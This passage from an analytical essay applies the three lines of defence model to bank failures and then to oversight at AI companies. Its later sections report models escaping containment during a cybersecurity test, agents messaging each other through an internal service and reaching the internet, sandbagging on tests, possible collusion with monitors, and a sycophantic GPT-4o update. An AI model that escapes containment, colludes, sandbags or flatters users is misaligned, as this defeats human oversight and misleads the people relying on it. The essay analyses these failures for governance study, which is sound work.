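Two better models can let fewer errors through even if their misses are more correlated. Suppose two models each miss 20% of problems, with a correlation of 0.2. By the earlier formula for two lines, 7.2% of problems get past both. If their successors each miss 5%, with a correlation of 0.5, only 2.6% get past both. But the second model now misses just over half of what the first one misses, up from 36%, so adding it reduces errors by a smaller proportion.

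Mixing different models helps, but the benefit is limited. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges were equivalent to only 3.5 independent ones, and neither a different model family nor a different prompt style eliminated their shared errors. In a programming study by Nogueira and colleagues, majority votes among three programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independence would have allowed when different models wrote them, and 27% when a single model wrote all three. Changing the wording of the prompt made almost no difference. Yet no combination of two models was more reliable than the best model alone, because weaker members could outvote it. If one objection had been enough to stop an answer, the weaker members could have raised false alarms but not overruled a correct objection.

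### Senior staff who work together for years

None of these experiments followed colleagues through a career. The students spent an average of about 48 hours on their anti-missile programs, the 2016 control-room task lasted about 48 minutes, and the Gujarat scheme ran for two years. A head of trading and a chief risk officer may work together for fifteen years. In that time they could learn each other's weak points and cover for them, which would make their failures less correlated. They could also come to share beliefs about electricity prices, particularly if the company promotes people who think like its current leaders. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

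The experiments with programs and language models also didn't test whether a checker reports the problems it finds, because the researchers recorded every correct answer. A chief risk officer may notice that a contract is dangerous and say nothing, because the chief executive supports it and will have a say in the officer's next promotion. The Gujarat auditors come closest to this situation, but an auditor who lost one plant as a client could look for another, while a senior employee has only one employer and often a deferred bonus that depends on staying there.

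The experimenters could also tell who was wrong, because they had a trusted program, a planted failure or a second pollution reading to check against. The bank may not find out for ten years whether its electricity prices were realistic, and even then people may disagree about whether the contracts were a bad decision or an unlucky one. Without an agreed answer, nobody can calculate how often two executives are wrong together.

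A large bank could experiment on its more junior reviewers. It could randomly choose which of them see the desk's analysis before writing their own, or which get individual feedback, and then compare how many planted errors each group finds. It could not do the same with its top managers, because it has only one chief risk officer and could not realistically stage a fake merger to see whether the directors object.

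## Inquiries and interviews at firms where several lines failed

Inquiries into bank failures can sometimes show what a chief risk officer does when the chief executive wants a deal, because investigators read the emails and minutes and question the people involved. No experiment can show this. Investigators can often establish what staff in each line knew, who controlled the information, how the firm paid and promoted its staff, and whether one cause disabled several lines or each failed for its own reasons. They can also find out whether anyone raised the alarm. In each of the four bank cases below, somebody noticed at least part of the problem.

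### Four weaknesses and two losses

Arndorfer and Minto based their criticisms of the model on recent banking scandals. The first was that first-line managers are responsible for controlling risk, but banks had mostly paid them for financial results. Arndorfer and Minto suggested keeping bonuses small and giving them only to people who had met a control objective. They did not say how a bank should pay a trader who meets the objective but makes the bank no money.

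They had two worries about the second line. Risk departments usually report formally to the board but deal with senior managers from day to day, so they may come to see things as the risk-takers do. Their staff may also lack the skill to test a complex model or value an asset that rarely trades, partly because the first line pays better. Internal auditors decide what to examine from a yearly assessment of where the risks are, and if that assessment is wrong, they audit the wrong things.

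Some of these weaknesses have a common cause. A bank that pays staff mainly for revenue gives its traders a reason to neglect controls and its most capable risk officers a reason to become traders.

UBS nearly collapsed after losing heavily on American mortgages in 2007. Its investment bank had built up large positions in mortgage-backed securities, and its controls and reporting did not keep up. General reports diluted the information so much that top managers did not see how exposed the bank was. Internal auditors examined the trading desk and found weaknesses in its controls, but they took months to finish their report, a delay Arndorfer and Minto consider critical. The diluted reporting to top managers does not explain why the auditors were slow.

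At Société Générale, the trader Jérôme Kerviel held unauthorised positions for more than a year before the scandal broke in 2008. Back-office and risk staff noticed irregularities and opened several inquiries, but Kerviel lied to them and nobody challenged his answers forcefully enough. The first line controlled the information because the inquiries relied on Kerviel's own explanations. Arndorfer and Minto attribute the failure to challenge him to a lack of skill in the second line. Back-office staff may also have lacked the standing to accuse a trader of lying.

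Arndorfer and Minto give each bank only a few sentences and rely on reports the banks wrote about themselves. Two later inquiries go into much more detail.

### Three Red reports at Commonwealth Bank

In 2017 AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency, took legal action against Commonwealth Bank over breaches of money laundering rules. The bank, the country's largest financial institution, had already been through several other scandals. The banking regulator, APRA, appointed a panel of three to find out what was wrong with how the bank was run. Their report, *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (Laker, Broadbent and Samuel, 2018), drew on interviews, board papers and a staff survey.

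They found that the bank's internal auditors had issued a "Red" report, their most serious grade, on its money-laundering controls in 2013, 2015 and 2016. In the second report, the auditors wrote that an issue from the first had not progressed because nobody owned the process. In the third, they listed significant issues from both earlier reports that managers still had not fixed.

The first line should have taken responsibility for the problem, but the bank admitted to the panel that business managers often did not do so for this kind of risk. The second line concentrated on financial risks such as bad loans, and its compliance staff were too few and too inexperienced. In the home-loan business, risk staff were checking files and making credit decisions, which was the first line's job and left them less time to challenge anyone. Two of the five measures of operational and compliance risk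 in the bank's risk appetite statement tracked how promptly staff recorded incidents or told regulators about breaches. A business could do well on both even if its controls against money laundering did not work. The risk department did not present money laundering to the board's risk committee as the bank's top operational risk until November 2016, after the third Red report.

The auditors' warnings reached the board's audit committee, but mostly as summaries. Its members did not routinely receive the Red reports, and few asked for them. The managers responsible did not have to appear before the committee, and nobody gave it regular figures on how often they had missed their deadlines. The committee discussed the second Red report in August 2015 but did not formally alert the risk committee. Although the chair of each committee sat on the other, the risk committee members who were not also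 on the audit committee could not remember receiving any of the Red reports on money laundering.

Pay gave senior managers little reason to hurry. Laker and colleagues found that it had "little sting" when risks turned out badly, at least until AUSTRAC acted, and that news of serious control gaps did not reliably reach the committee that set pay. They also had doubts about the risk officers inside each business unit, who reported mainly to the group's chief risk officer but also to the executive whose business they were there to challenge.

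The panel put most of the blame on culture. Years of high profits had convinced people throughout the bank that it was well run and cautious, and some of the people the panel interviewed called the audit committee "world class". Staff trusted their colleagues, valued consensus, and excused poor results if the intentions had been good. This is the kind of widespread common cause that Reason had in mind, and it helps explain why managers let deadlines slip, risk staff said so little, and directors did not ask to read the reports.

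But the auditors worked in the same culture and found the problem three times, so the three lines did not all miss it. The bank failed because nobody with the power to fix the problem did so in time.

The earlier arithmetic assumed that one warning is enough to stop a problem. Suppose instead that three independent lines together miss only one problem in a thousand, but the executives and directors they warn fail to act on three in ten warnings. About 30% of problems then get through, and a fourth line would barely change that. If all the lines warn the same few people, those people are a common cause of failure, however independent the lines are.

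### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Archegos Capital Management invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. Through contracts called swaps, Credit Suisse paid Archegos when the price of certain shares rose, and Archegos paid Credit Suisse when it fell. The bank bought the same shares, so its gains and losses on them should have offset these payments. But if prices fell and Archegos could not pay, the bank would be left with shares it could sell only at a loss. It required a deposit, called margin, against this risk. In March 2021 Archegos defaulted, the margin was far too small, and the bank lost about $5.5 billion.

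Credit Suisse's board asked four directors and a law firm to investigate, and their *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) draws on more than 80 interviews. The investigators concluded that both the business and the risk department had all the information they needed and did not act on it. They did not find that the bank's staff had committed fraud or that the bank lacked risk controls.

The first line was the unit that served hedge funds. In 2019 it agreed to Archegos's request to cut the standard deposit on swaps from an average of 20% to 7.5%. This seemed reasonable because Archegos's bets on falling prices then offset many of its bets on rising ones. By September 2020 that was no longer true, and because the deposits stayed fixed while the shares rose, they had shrunk to 5.9% of the value of the swaps. The head of the unit's own risk team had died early in 2020, and his replacement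 was a sales executive who had looked after Archegos for years and had never worked in risk.

The second line, a separate credit risk department, had set a $250 million limit on the bank's estimated loss on Archegos in a severe market crash. In July 2020 the estimate reached $828 million. The business asked for a milder test, called "Bad Week", and the department agreed, but Archegos broke the limit on that test as well. Early in 2021 the department lowered Archegos's credit rating and, at about the same time, doubled its limit.

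In September 2020 one of the department's analysts told his supervisor that the business's risk team was "run by a salesperson learning the role" and had lost the people who would stand up to clients. The following February he warned that Archegos held the same shares through other banks, and that it might have to sell them if those banks all asked for larger deposits. His department suggested asking Archegos for another $1 billion. The business objected that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". The bank settled for $500 million, most of which was spare money that Archegos already kept there.

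The third line had also found weaknesses by October 2020, when internal auditors gave the credit risk department's control of trading clients a C-minus. They counted 1,004 unresolved breaches of limits across the bank's clients. New trades or movements of collateral had caused 180, which had been open for an average of 47 days, and market movements had caused the other 824, open for an average of 100 days. Five months before the collapse, the auditors had described the slowness that allowed Archegos to stay over its limits, but a finding about slow procedures doesn't identify which client to worry about.

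Credit Suisse even had an extra layer of review, a committee of senior executives created after the bank lost $214 million on another hedge fund, Malachite, in March 2020. The committee reviewed clients whose risks were large compared with the revenue they brought in. It discussed Archegos that September but set no deadline for reducing the risk. On 8 March 2021 it decided to move Archegos to stricter deposit rules and, if that made no progress within about a week, to ask for $250 million. The stricter rules would have required about $1.3 billion immediately, and nobody on the committee could later say where the smaller figure came from. The bank never collected the $250 million. Between 11 and 19 March it paid Archegos $2.4 billion in gains on the swaps, which both the business's risk team and the credit risk department approved.

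The investigators thought that the committee gave its members "false comfort" and that warnings went no further once they reached it. This is unusually direct evidence for the critics' claim that adding a layer can reassure people without protecting them.

### What the lines at Credit Suisse shared

The credit risk department depended on the first line for details. Its own system showed Archegos's total holdings but not the individual shares, and the department had to ask the business to run any special test. The bank's risk committees saw figures that were four to six weeks old. Confidentiality rules, in turn, kept the business's risk team from seeing some of what the credit risk staff knew about Archegos, such as its exact wealth and cash reserves. Better data might have made the danger more vivid, but everyone involved already had enough information to see it.

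Cost-cutting weakened both lines. Headcount in the American part of the hedge fund business fell 44% between 2015 and 2020. In the risk function, 37 of the 94 managing directors in place in 2019 had left by the end of March 2021, and the bank mostly filled such posts by promoting more junior staff. The chief executive, Thomas Gottstein, accepted that both lines had lost experienced people but said that, among the causes, this was "certainly not the only one or the main one" (Fortune, 2021).

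Both lines also wanted to keep the client. Archegos brought in $16 million of revenue in 2020, and the business expected $40 million in 2021. When credit risk staff argued for a temporary increase in a limit, they gave the business's own reason, that a sudden demand for margin could do "irreversible damage to the client relationship". The Swiss financial regulator's report, FINMA's *Archegos* (2023), similarly found that when Archegos exceeded a limit, staff took the client's side, asked for too little extra money and raised the limit. This is close to what Arndorfer and Minto feared, that second-line staff would come to think like those in the first.

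The bank recorded the swaps in British subsidiaries, whose chief risk officer could have objected to them. But the same person was also chief risk officer of the whole investment bank, so the bank did not get a second opinion from the subsidiaries.

Bonuses at Credit Suisse did little to discourage risk-taking. FINMA's *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* notes that variable pay fell only modestly while the bank's results swung widely and it cut dividends sharply. Global Relay's *Swiss regulator calls for more powers after Credit Suisse collapse* quotes FINMA's view that these bonuses "essentially amounted to a fixed salary over time" and mainly encouraged short-term profit. The figures cover the whole bank, so they do not show whether risk officers earned more when the hedge fund business did well. FINMA later ordered UBS, which had taken over Credit Suisse, to set certain employees' bonuses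 only after a control function had assessed the risks they had taken, which UBS already did. The rule should give risk staff more influence, although traders may tell them less as a result.

Other failures were specific to one line. Neither of the two heads of the hedge fund business thought he was responsible for American swaps clients. The credit risk staff had distrusted one of their main measures of exposure since a model change in January 2020, so they tended to discount the breaches it showed.

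The four banks compare as follows:

| Bank | Who noticed something | What happened next | Causes that affected several lines or departments | Causes specific to one line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | Internal audit | The auditors took months to finish their report | Diluted reports | Slow auditing |
| Société Générale | Back-office and risk staff | They accepted the trader's false answers | One trader's lies | Too little skill or standing in the second line |
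| Commonwealth Bank | Internal audit, three times | Managers missed deadlines and directors did not insist | Complacency, and pay with few penalties | Overstretched compliance staff |
| Credit Suisse | A credit risk analyst; internal audit in general terms | Senior staff settled for weak measures | Cost-cutting, and the wish to keep a client | No clear head of the American swaps business |

The second column supports defenders of the model, since the later lines saw things that the first line had missed or ignored and so were not simply copies of it. Critics can point to the third column, where most of the warnings failed because the people who received them were reluctant to act. That reluctance had the same sources in several parts of the bank. The experiments with programs and language models could not have detected this shared reluctance.

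### Potemkin villages and risks from the top

The British Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which found blurred lines and low-status risk staff, looked at banks as a group. In *Changing banking for good* (2013), it wrote that banks had built "Potemkin villages" that gave "the appearance of effective control and oversight without the reality". The executives who best understood the risks were sometimes cut off from the board or lacked the status to speak up. Banks paid bonuses before anyone knew how a deal would turn out, and imposed small penalties or none. Senior bankers escaped blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Very few people blew the whistle, even on the blatant manipulation of Libor, a benchmark interest rate.

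The commission wanted the heads of risk, compliance and internal audit to have direct access to the board and much stronger protection for their independence. Commonwealth Bank's experience suggests that access is not enough. Its auditors met the chair of the audit committee before each meeting and often talked to him in between, but the board did not make managers fix the problems the auditors had found.

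Another of the commission's proposals fits the later cases better. It wanted banks to assign every key responsibility to a named senior person, who would keep it even after delegating the work or taking part in a group decision. Schuett quotes Davies and Zhivitskaya on the problem this addresses: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Nobody at Commonwealth Bank was responsible for the money-laundering controls, and nobody at Credit Suisse thought he was in charge of American swaps clients.

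The *Roads to Ruin* studies of corporate crises argue instead that no line examines risks that come from the board. Internal auditors and risk managers report to the directors, so they find it hard to say that the directors have chosen a reckless strategy or do not understand the business. The researchers sold board evaluations, so they stood to gain if companies believed them.

Their argument is still good, and both later cases offer it some support. Commonwealth Bank's audit committee was part of the problem, but the board's yearly self-assessments had described the committee as working well, and only an outside panel disagreed. Credit Suisse's auditors could give the credit risk department a C-minus, but it would have been much harder for them to tell the board that the bank had cut costs too far. The board's own investigators criticised "injudicious cost-cutting" only after the bank had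 lost $5.5 billion.

### What people inside the lines describe

Unlike inquiries, Zhivitskaya's interviews with people in London financial firms did not start from a disaster, which makes them a useful check. Her warning that risk staff may see only what the first line shows them fits Société Générale, where the control staff relied on the trader's own explanations. It fits Credit Suisse less well, because the credit risk staff there knew they could not see individual positions and could ask for them.

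At Commonwealth Bank, knowledge also failed to pass from the risk function to the business units. One employee told the panel that the risk function wrote policies that were then "thrown out there" to the business units without enough training. The guide to managing operational risk was 119 pages long. Others described risk staff as "consumed by process". A first line that does not understand the rules will break them without knowing it, and so will not report the breaches.

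The bank's chief risk officer and the chair of the board's risk committee had the clearest shared blind spot. Both were respected experts, and they worked closely together. Others at the committee's meetings had the impression that the real meeting had already taken place. Both men's experience was mainly in financial risk, and the bank later acknowledged that they knew less about operational risk and compliance. The chair could have challenged the chief risk officer very well on bad loans, but he was likely to overlook the same things on money laundering. Since the chief risk officer largely decided which new issues the committee heard about, the other members had little chance to catch what the two men missed.

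Internal audit can also move closer to management than the model's diagram suggests. In 2017 Commonwealth Bank's audit committee asked the auditors to monitor whether managers had fixed their problems, including those that other people had found. The committee expected the second line to take over once it was able to. This was a sensible response to an emergency, but it gave the auditors a job they would later have to audit. The IIA's 2025 survey suggests that such arrangements are common.

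People who talk to investigators after a disaster also have reasons to protect themselves. Both heads of Credit Suisse's hedge fund business said they had not been familiar with Archegos before it defaulted, but since November 2019 they had received weekly risk reports that singled it out. They may have been protecting themselves, or they may not have read the reports, and these would be different problems for the bank.

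### Why inquiries can mislead

An inquiry into a disaster will nearly always find that every line failed, because any working line would have prevented the disaster. In the earlier example of 10,000 problems, three independent lines let 10 through, and each of those 10 would lead to an inquiry that found three failed lines. The second and third lines would also have caught 990 problems the desk missed, but nobody would publish a report on those. With the bad culture there would be 343 disasters instead of 10, but each one would look much the same. The four cases therefore can't show how often lines fail together, though they are much better evidence about how it happens.

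Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Credit Suisse's auditors counted 1,004 unresolved breaches of limits, and presumably very few of the clients involved went on to collapse. Staff had learned from experience that a breach usually came to nothing. But the Archegos position was unusually large. According to FINMA, it was worth $24 billion by March 2021, four times as much as the position for the bank's next largest hedge fund client and more than half of the group's equity.

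Several banks dealt with Archegos at the same time, which also allows an unusual comparison. BDO's *Credit Suisse and the Archegos collapse* credits other banks, including Goldman Sachs, with risk systems that let them respond in time. Most large banks use the three lines model, so these banks probably did too. If so, banks using the same model had very different results with the same client, which supports the view that implementation matters most. But this does not show that the second or third line saved the other banks. They had asked Archegos for larger deposits and adjusted them as its holdings changed, which may have been the work of their first lines. FINMA also notes that several investment banks suffered large losses, so not all of the others escaped.

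### Was it the model or the way banks used it?

Commonwealth Bank is the strongest example of failure due to poor implementation of the three lines model. Laker and colleagues called the model relatively simple in concept and concluded that the bank "has not implemented it effectively", despite several attempts over the years. Each business unit had its own version, often without documents to explain it. The panel's remedy was to implement the model properly, with business managers taking ownership of their risks and risk staff returning to their role of review and challenge.

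In its response to the inquiry, Commonwealth Bank (2018) agreed and promised to make "three lines of accountability", its name for the model, a consistent way of working. The bank has since reported that it has dealt with all 35 of the panel's recommendations. This is evidence that it has done a lot of work, but not yet that its lines catch more problems.

The panel's staff came from APRA and from Oliver Wyman, a consultancy that had already defended the model with the same diagnosis, so this was not a test of the model by people with no prior view of it. The diagnosis may well be right, and the problems the panel describes are specific and serious.

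Credit Suisse is a harder case for the model's defenders. The bank had a separate credit risk department, limits, regular reports, an internal audit and several committees. The investigators blamed incompetence, thin staffing and a culture that avoided difficult conversations, rather than the structure. A defender can reasonably answer that a bank has not really implemented the model if its risk officers are too junior to enforce a limit. However, if proper implementation includes skilled staff, enough money, brave managers and a healthy culture, then any failure can be blamed on poor implementation. It also means that the model gives little protection to firms that lack these things, although they need it most.

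Critics who blame culture have the same difficulty. After a disaster, investigators can always find complacency, deference or greed somewhere in a large bank, but they could also find it in many banks that had no disaster. To test their explanations, both sides would have to define good implementation or bad culture in advance, then compare banks that have it with banks that do not.

### The missing studies

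When Schuett reviewed the evidence in 2022, he found no high-quality study of whether the three lines model as a whole reduces risk. He offers several tentative reasons. Researchers can't randomly assign companies to different structures. The model is so flexible that two firms that claim to use it may have little in common. And practitioners care mainly about financial performance, so academics have an incentive to study that instead.

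He regards past scandals as weak evidence against the model, since firms may have implemented it badly. He also regards its popularity as weak evidence in its favour, since firms may have kept what they already had. He takes the criticisms seriously but does not think they discredit the whole model.

There is more evidence for internal audit alone. Schuett cites studies that link it to stronger internal controls and to better prevention and detection of fraud. In one study, Carcello and colleagues surveyed heads of audit at 37 multinational companies in Germany and compared audited and unaudited business units within the same company. Managers of the audited units reported a greater decline in risk. Comparing units within one company is a good design because they share a board and much of their culture. But the study measured managers' perceptions of risk, and an audit might reassure a manager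 without making anything safer.

Schuett also mentions a study of Denmark's 500 largest companies, which found that companies following first- and second-line practices more closely tended to do better financially. This is encouraging, but profitable companies can also afford better risk departments. A company can also make good profits for years while a serious risk builds up, as Commonwealth Bank did.

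Settling the dispute would require a figure for how often one line catches what another has missed, and none of these results supplies it. Some firms probably have the records to begin estimating it. Commonwealth Bank kept a database of risks, controls and incidents, and its auditors graded their reports. Someone could take every Red report from the past ten years and check whether the second line had already rated the same problem as serious. If it had done so in only a few cases, the auditors would be adding a great deal. The count would still leave out anything that both lines had missed, so it could not show that three lines were enough, even if it showed that the third was useful.

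## Oversight functions inside AI companies and what they share

AI companies adopted the three lines model late, if at all. In 2022, Schuett found no mention of it in the big technology companies' filings with the US stock-market regulator, although they all seemed to have internal auditors. Smaller laboratories such as OpenAI and DeepMind did not seem to use the model either. OpenAI has since published its own detailed procedures, parts of which closely resemble the bank's lines.

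### Schuett's three lines for an AI company

In Schuett's proposal, the first line is the people who do the research and build the products. Responsibility for risk starts with the research leads who run individual projects at a laboratory, or with the managers of individual AI products at a big technology company. Above them are the heads of broader areas, and then an executive such as the chief technology officer. Schuett wants these people to find, estimate and reduce the risks in their own work, for example by letting outsiders use a model only through the company's interface.

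For the second line, Schuett wants a chief risk officer who reports both to the chief executive and to the board's risk committee. The third line is internal audit, as at a bank. When a laboratory wants to release a model, the research lead, like the head of the bank's energy desk, knows the product best and has a lot to gain from approval.

Schuett expects the three lines to close gaps between teams, make existing precautions work better and help directors oversee managers. He warns that evidence from other industries may not apply to AI companies, because they concentrate on research and their technology creates broader risks. His main concern is harm to society, whereas a bank's lines mostly protect the bank's own money. An auditor who considered only the company's interests might give little attention to risks to people outside it.

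Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues separately for the third line at companies that build the most capable models. Schuett means a permanent department like the one at a bank, though people in AI often call any test of a model an audit. Suppose a team tests whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. Without repeating the test, the auditors could check whether the team had the time and skill to find the ability if it existed, and what managers did with the result.

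Schuett argues that dangerous abilities can emerge in a model without anyone predicting or noticing them, and that the leading developers do not seem to follow best practice in risk governance. Internal auditors could identify procedures that do not work, give directors a more accurate picture and act as a contact for whistleblowers. He also warns that audits slow things down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on the individual auditors' ability. Capture would bring back correlated failure, because the auditors would come to see risks as the managers do. Commonwealth Bank's auditors found the same problem three times without getting it fixed, so an AI company would also have to decide who must act on an audit's findings.

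### Who checks whom at OpenAI

OpenAI's rules for deciding whether a model is safe to release are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of which dates from 15 April 2025. The rules apply to risks that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI tracks three sources of such harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A decision goes through these steps:

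1. Staff test the model and put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, decides whether the model has reached a dangerous level of ability.
3. If it has, the group reads a second report, on the planned safeguards, and judges whether they are good enough.
4. The group makes a recommendation to the chief executive, or to someone the chief executive has designated, who takes the final decision.
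5. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The chief executive has most of the power in this arrangement. He or someone he designates appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms, picks its chair, decides on reappointments and funds safeguards. He can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster". In the IIA's terms, the group belongs to the second line, because it advises management and management chooses it. A head of internal audit, whom the board appoints, has much more protection.

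OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May to show how the company meets new laws in California and the European Union, involves more officers. The heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer and the general counsel can all propose changes to this second framework, as can the advisory group and senior executives. The legal department runs the process. Important changes go to the board committee and to the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, who oversee these risks for EU purposes. At Credit Suisse, the chief risk officer of the British subsidiaries was also the investment bank's chief risk officer. The framework does not name the Irish directors, so readers cannot tell from it how separate they are from the parent company.

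OpenAI mentions no internal audit department in either document. It may have one that looks at its accounts, but neither framework gives it a part in safety decisions. OpenAI promises a yearly assessment of the newer framework, with its lawyers considering what should go into it. OpenAI also leaves out who sits on the advisory group, how it pays them and how often the chief executive has gone against their advice.

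OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), published a day earlier, covered a *Financial Times* report that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said that the team remained. Outsiders could not easily check which account was right, although the head of preparedness was among the officers OpenAI had listed in May.

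Anthropic and Google DeepMind have safety frameworks too, and the companies borrow from one another. OpenAI noted in 2025 that its two reports parallel ones in Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework had partly informed its criteria for which risks to track. Borrowing spreads good practice, but it could also spread a gap from one company to the next. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, where Schuett found an internal audit function in 2022, but that does not show that the auditors examine the safety of AI models. It also does not show who can stop a release at Google DeepMind or Anthropic, and this cannot be inferred from OpenAI's arrangements.

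### Documented links and suspected ones

OpenAI's documents establish some of the things its overseers have in common. Others are guesses, even if some are good ones.

| What several functions may share | What OpenAI has published | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial pressure and equity | It may relax safeguards, on conditions, if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones (April 2025) | That reviewers own shares and judge more leniently because of them |
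| One chief executive | The chief executive or a designee appoints the advisory group and takes the final decision (April 2025) | That members soften their advice |
| The same test results | The advisory group and the chief executive rely on the same reports, and the board committee can ask management for information (April 2025) | That errors in the tests reach the board uncorrected |
| Research culture | The advisory group consists of company leaders (April 2025) | That they make the same assumptions about what models can do |
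| AI reviewers | AI monitors watch other AI systems (April 2025), and OpenAI's strongest models test its containment (November 2026) | That the reviewers have the same blind spots as the models they check |

The shared test results are the best-documented link and probably the most important. Readers of the Capabilities Report will all miss what the tests missed unless one of them has another source of information. The advisory group may ask independent experts for an opinion, but OpenAI describes this as an opinion on the evidence the group receives. Tests run by outsiders would add a separate source, and OpenAI promises them when it thinks a release warrants them and they are "available and feasible".

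A model could also cause this kind of failure. OpenAI says it is studying "sandbagging", in which a model does worse in a test than it would in real use. A model that did this successfully would mislead the testers, the advisory group, the chief executive and the board all at once. OpenAI aims to find test methods that overcome sandbagging or, failing that, to assume a cautious upper limit for what the model can do.

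Much less is known about pay. Technology companies commonly pay staff partly in shares. If OpenAI's researchers, reviewers and executives all hold shares, delaying a big release could cost them all money, much as the insurer's bonuses gave its risk staff a reason to keep quiet. Shares that people must hold for years could also make them more careful, because a disaster would wipe out the shares' value. Nobody outside the company can tell which effect is stronger without knowing the terms on which staff hold shares.

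The rule about rivals is a clearer case of commercial pressure, because it can change the standard every reviewer applies. If another company releases a model with dangerous abilities and weaker protection, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. The announcement at least lets outsiders object. But if OpenAI misjudged the rival's model, all its reviewers would work to a standard that was too low, and even a reviewer who applied it perfectly would not notice anything wrong.

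OpenAI's 2025 framework includes plans for a "monitor AI" that supervises the actions of AI agents, with human approval for some actions. OpenAI set no limit on how closely the monitor may resemble the model it watches. The experiments with panels of language models suggest that there should be a limit, since models from the same family tend to make the same mistakes. OpenAI does address the worse possibility that a model might collude with its overseers. If testing shows that a highly capable model can collude or tends to, OpenAI requires safeguards that withstand it.

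### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Ten days after the date on its framework, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gives an unusually frank account of how the update got through the company's checks.

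OpenAI trains such models partly by rewarding responses that score well on several measures, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. For this update it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting the flattery. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, said that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

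The model then went through four kinds of check:

- **Automated tests.** The results generally looked good, including those on behaviour, but none of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy.
- **Safety tests.** These could block a release, but they dealt mostly with malicious users, along with questions on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI used its tests for problems such as deception mainly to follow progress.
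- **A trial with a small number of users.** They seemed to like the new version.
- **Expert testers.** These are experienced model designers who spend time talking to each model before its release. Some of them said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

The testers' doubts were vague. Staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but OpenAI had not made it an explicit part of the hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. The update had scored well and satisfied users, and OpenAI released it despite what it called "subjective flags". It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

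Two of the checks shared a weakness with the training. Users' ratings had helped shape the model, and the trial measured success partly by the same kind of rating. A model trained to please people will presumably do well in a test of whether it pleased them. The bank's validators made a similar mistake with the desk's price history. The automated tests missed the sycophancy because nobody had added a test for it. Researchers at OpenAI were already studying mirroring and emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

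Somebody did notice something, as at Commonwealth Bank and Credit Suisse, but the people in charge gave it too little weight. Willison (2025), commenting the day the account appeared, thought the biggest mistake was to put the results of the automated tests and the user trial ahead of the testers' judgement. Three favourable results look like strong evidence if they are independent, but here none of the three could have revealed much about flattery, and only the testers' check did.

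The decision looks easier now than it did then. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and its testers may have felt uneasy about some that turned out to be fine. If any vague doubt could stop a release, OpenAI would rarely release anything, or testers who had such doubts would learn not to mention them. A record of how often their earlier doubts had proved right would have helped, but the account does not include one.

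Monitoring after release worked fairly well. By Sunday, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Monitoring is a reasonable last layer for mistakes that a company can undo, but it would be of little use if a model had already helped someone make a weapon.

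OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to consider an early trial with volunteers, and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the trial results look good. It did not say who would have the authority to block a release. OpenAI's account does not mention the Safety Advisory Group, its most senior safety committee, probably because flattery is not among the severe harms that the group's framework covers. The group may therefore not have protected against this problem.

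### The pause of September 2026

By 2026 OpenAI was dealing with models that could escape the systems meant to contain them. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, is the fullest public account of its current precautions. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarised it in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

In July, OpenAI's models got round the controls that should have kept them off the internet during a cybersecurity test. They broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems and into those of Hugging Face, another AI company. One internal service weakened two barriers, because agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used it to leave messages for each other and to reach the internet. An engineer who traced what each barrier depended on, as nuclear engineers do, might have found this. OpenAI began to treat the events as a security incident the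 day after the service became unstable and stopped working.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from 18 August, gives a second reason for concern. Early evidence suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the highest level of hacking ability in the *Preparedness Framework*. The 2025 version says that development must stop at that level until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI had paused part of its newest model's training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. Constantin estimates that the new monitoring, an extra layer of oversight, requires about 20% more computing.

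On 20 September an agent in training got limited access to the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, and added blocks in two independent layers.

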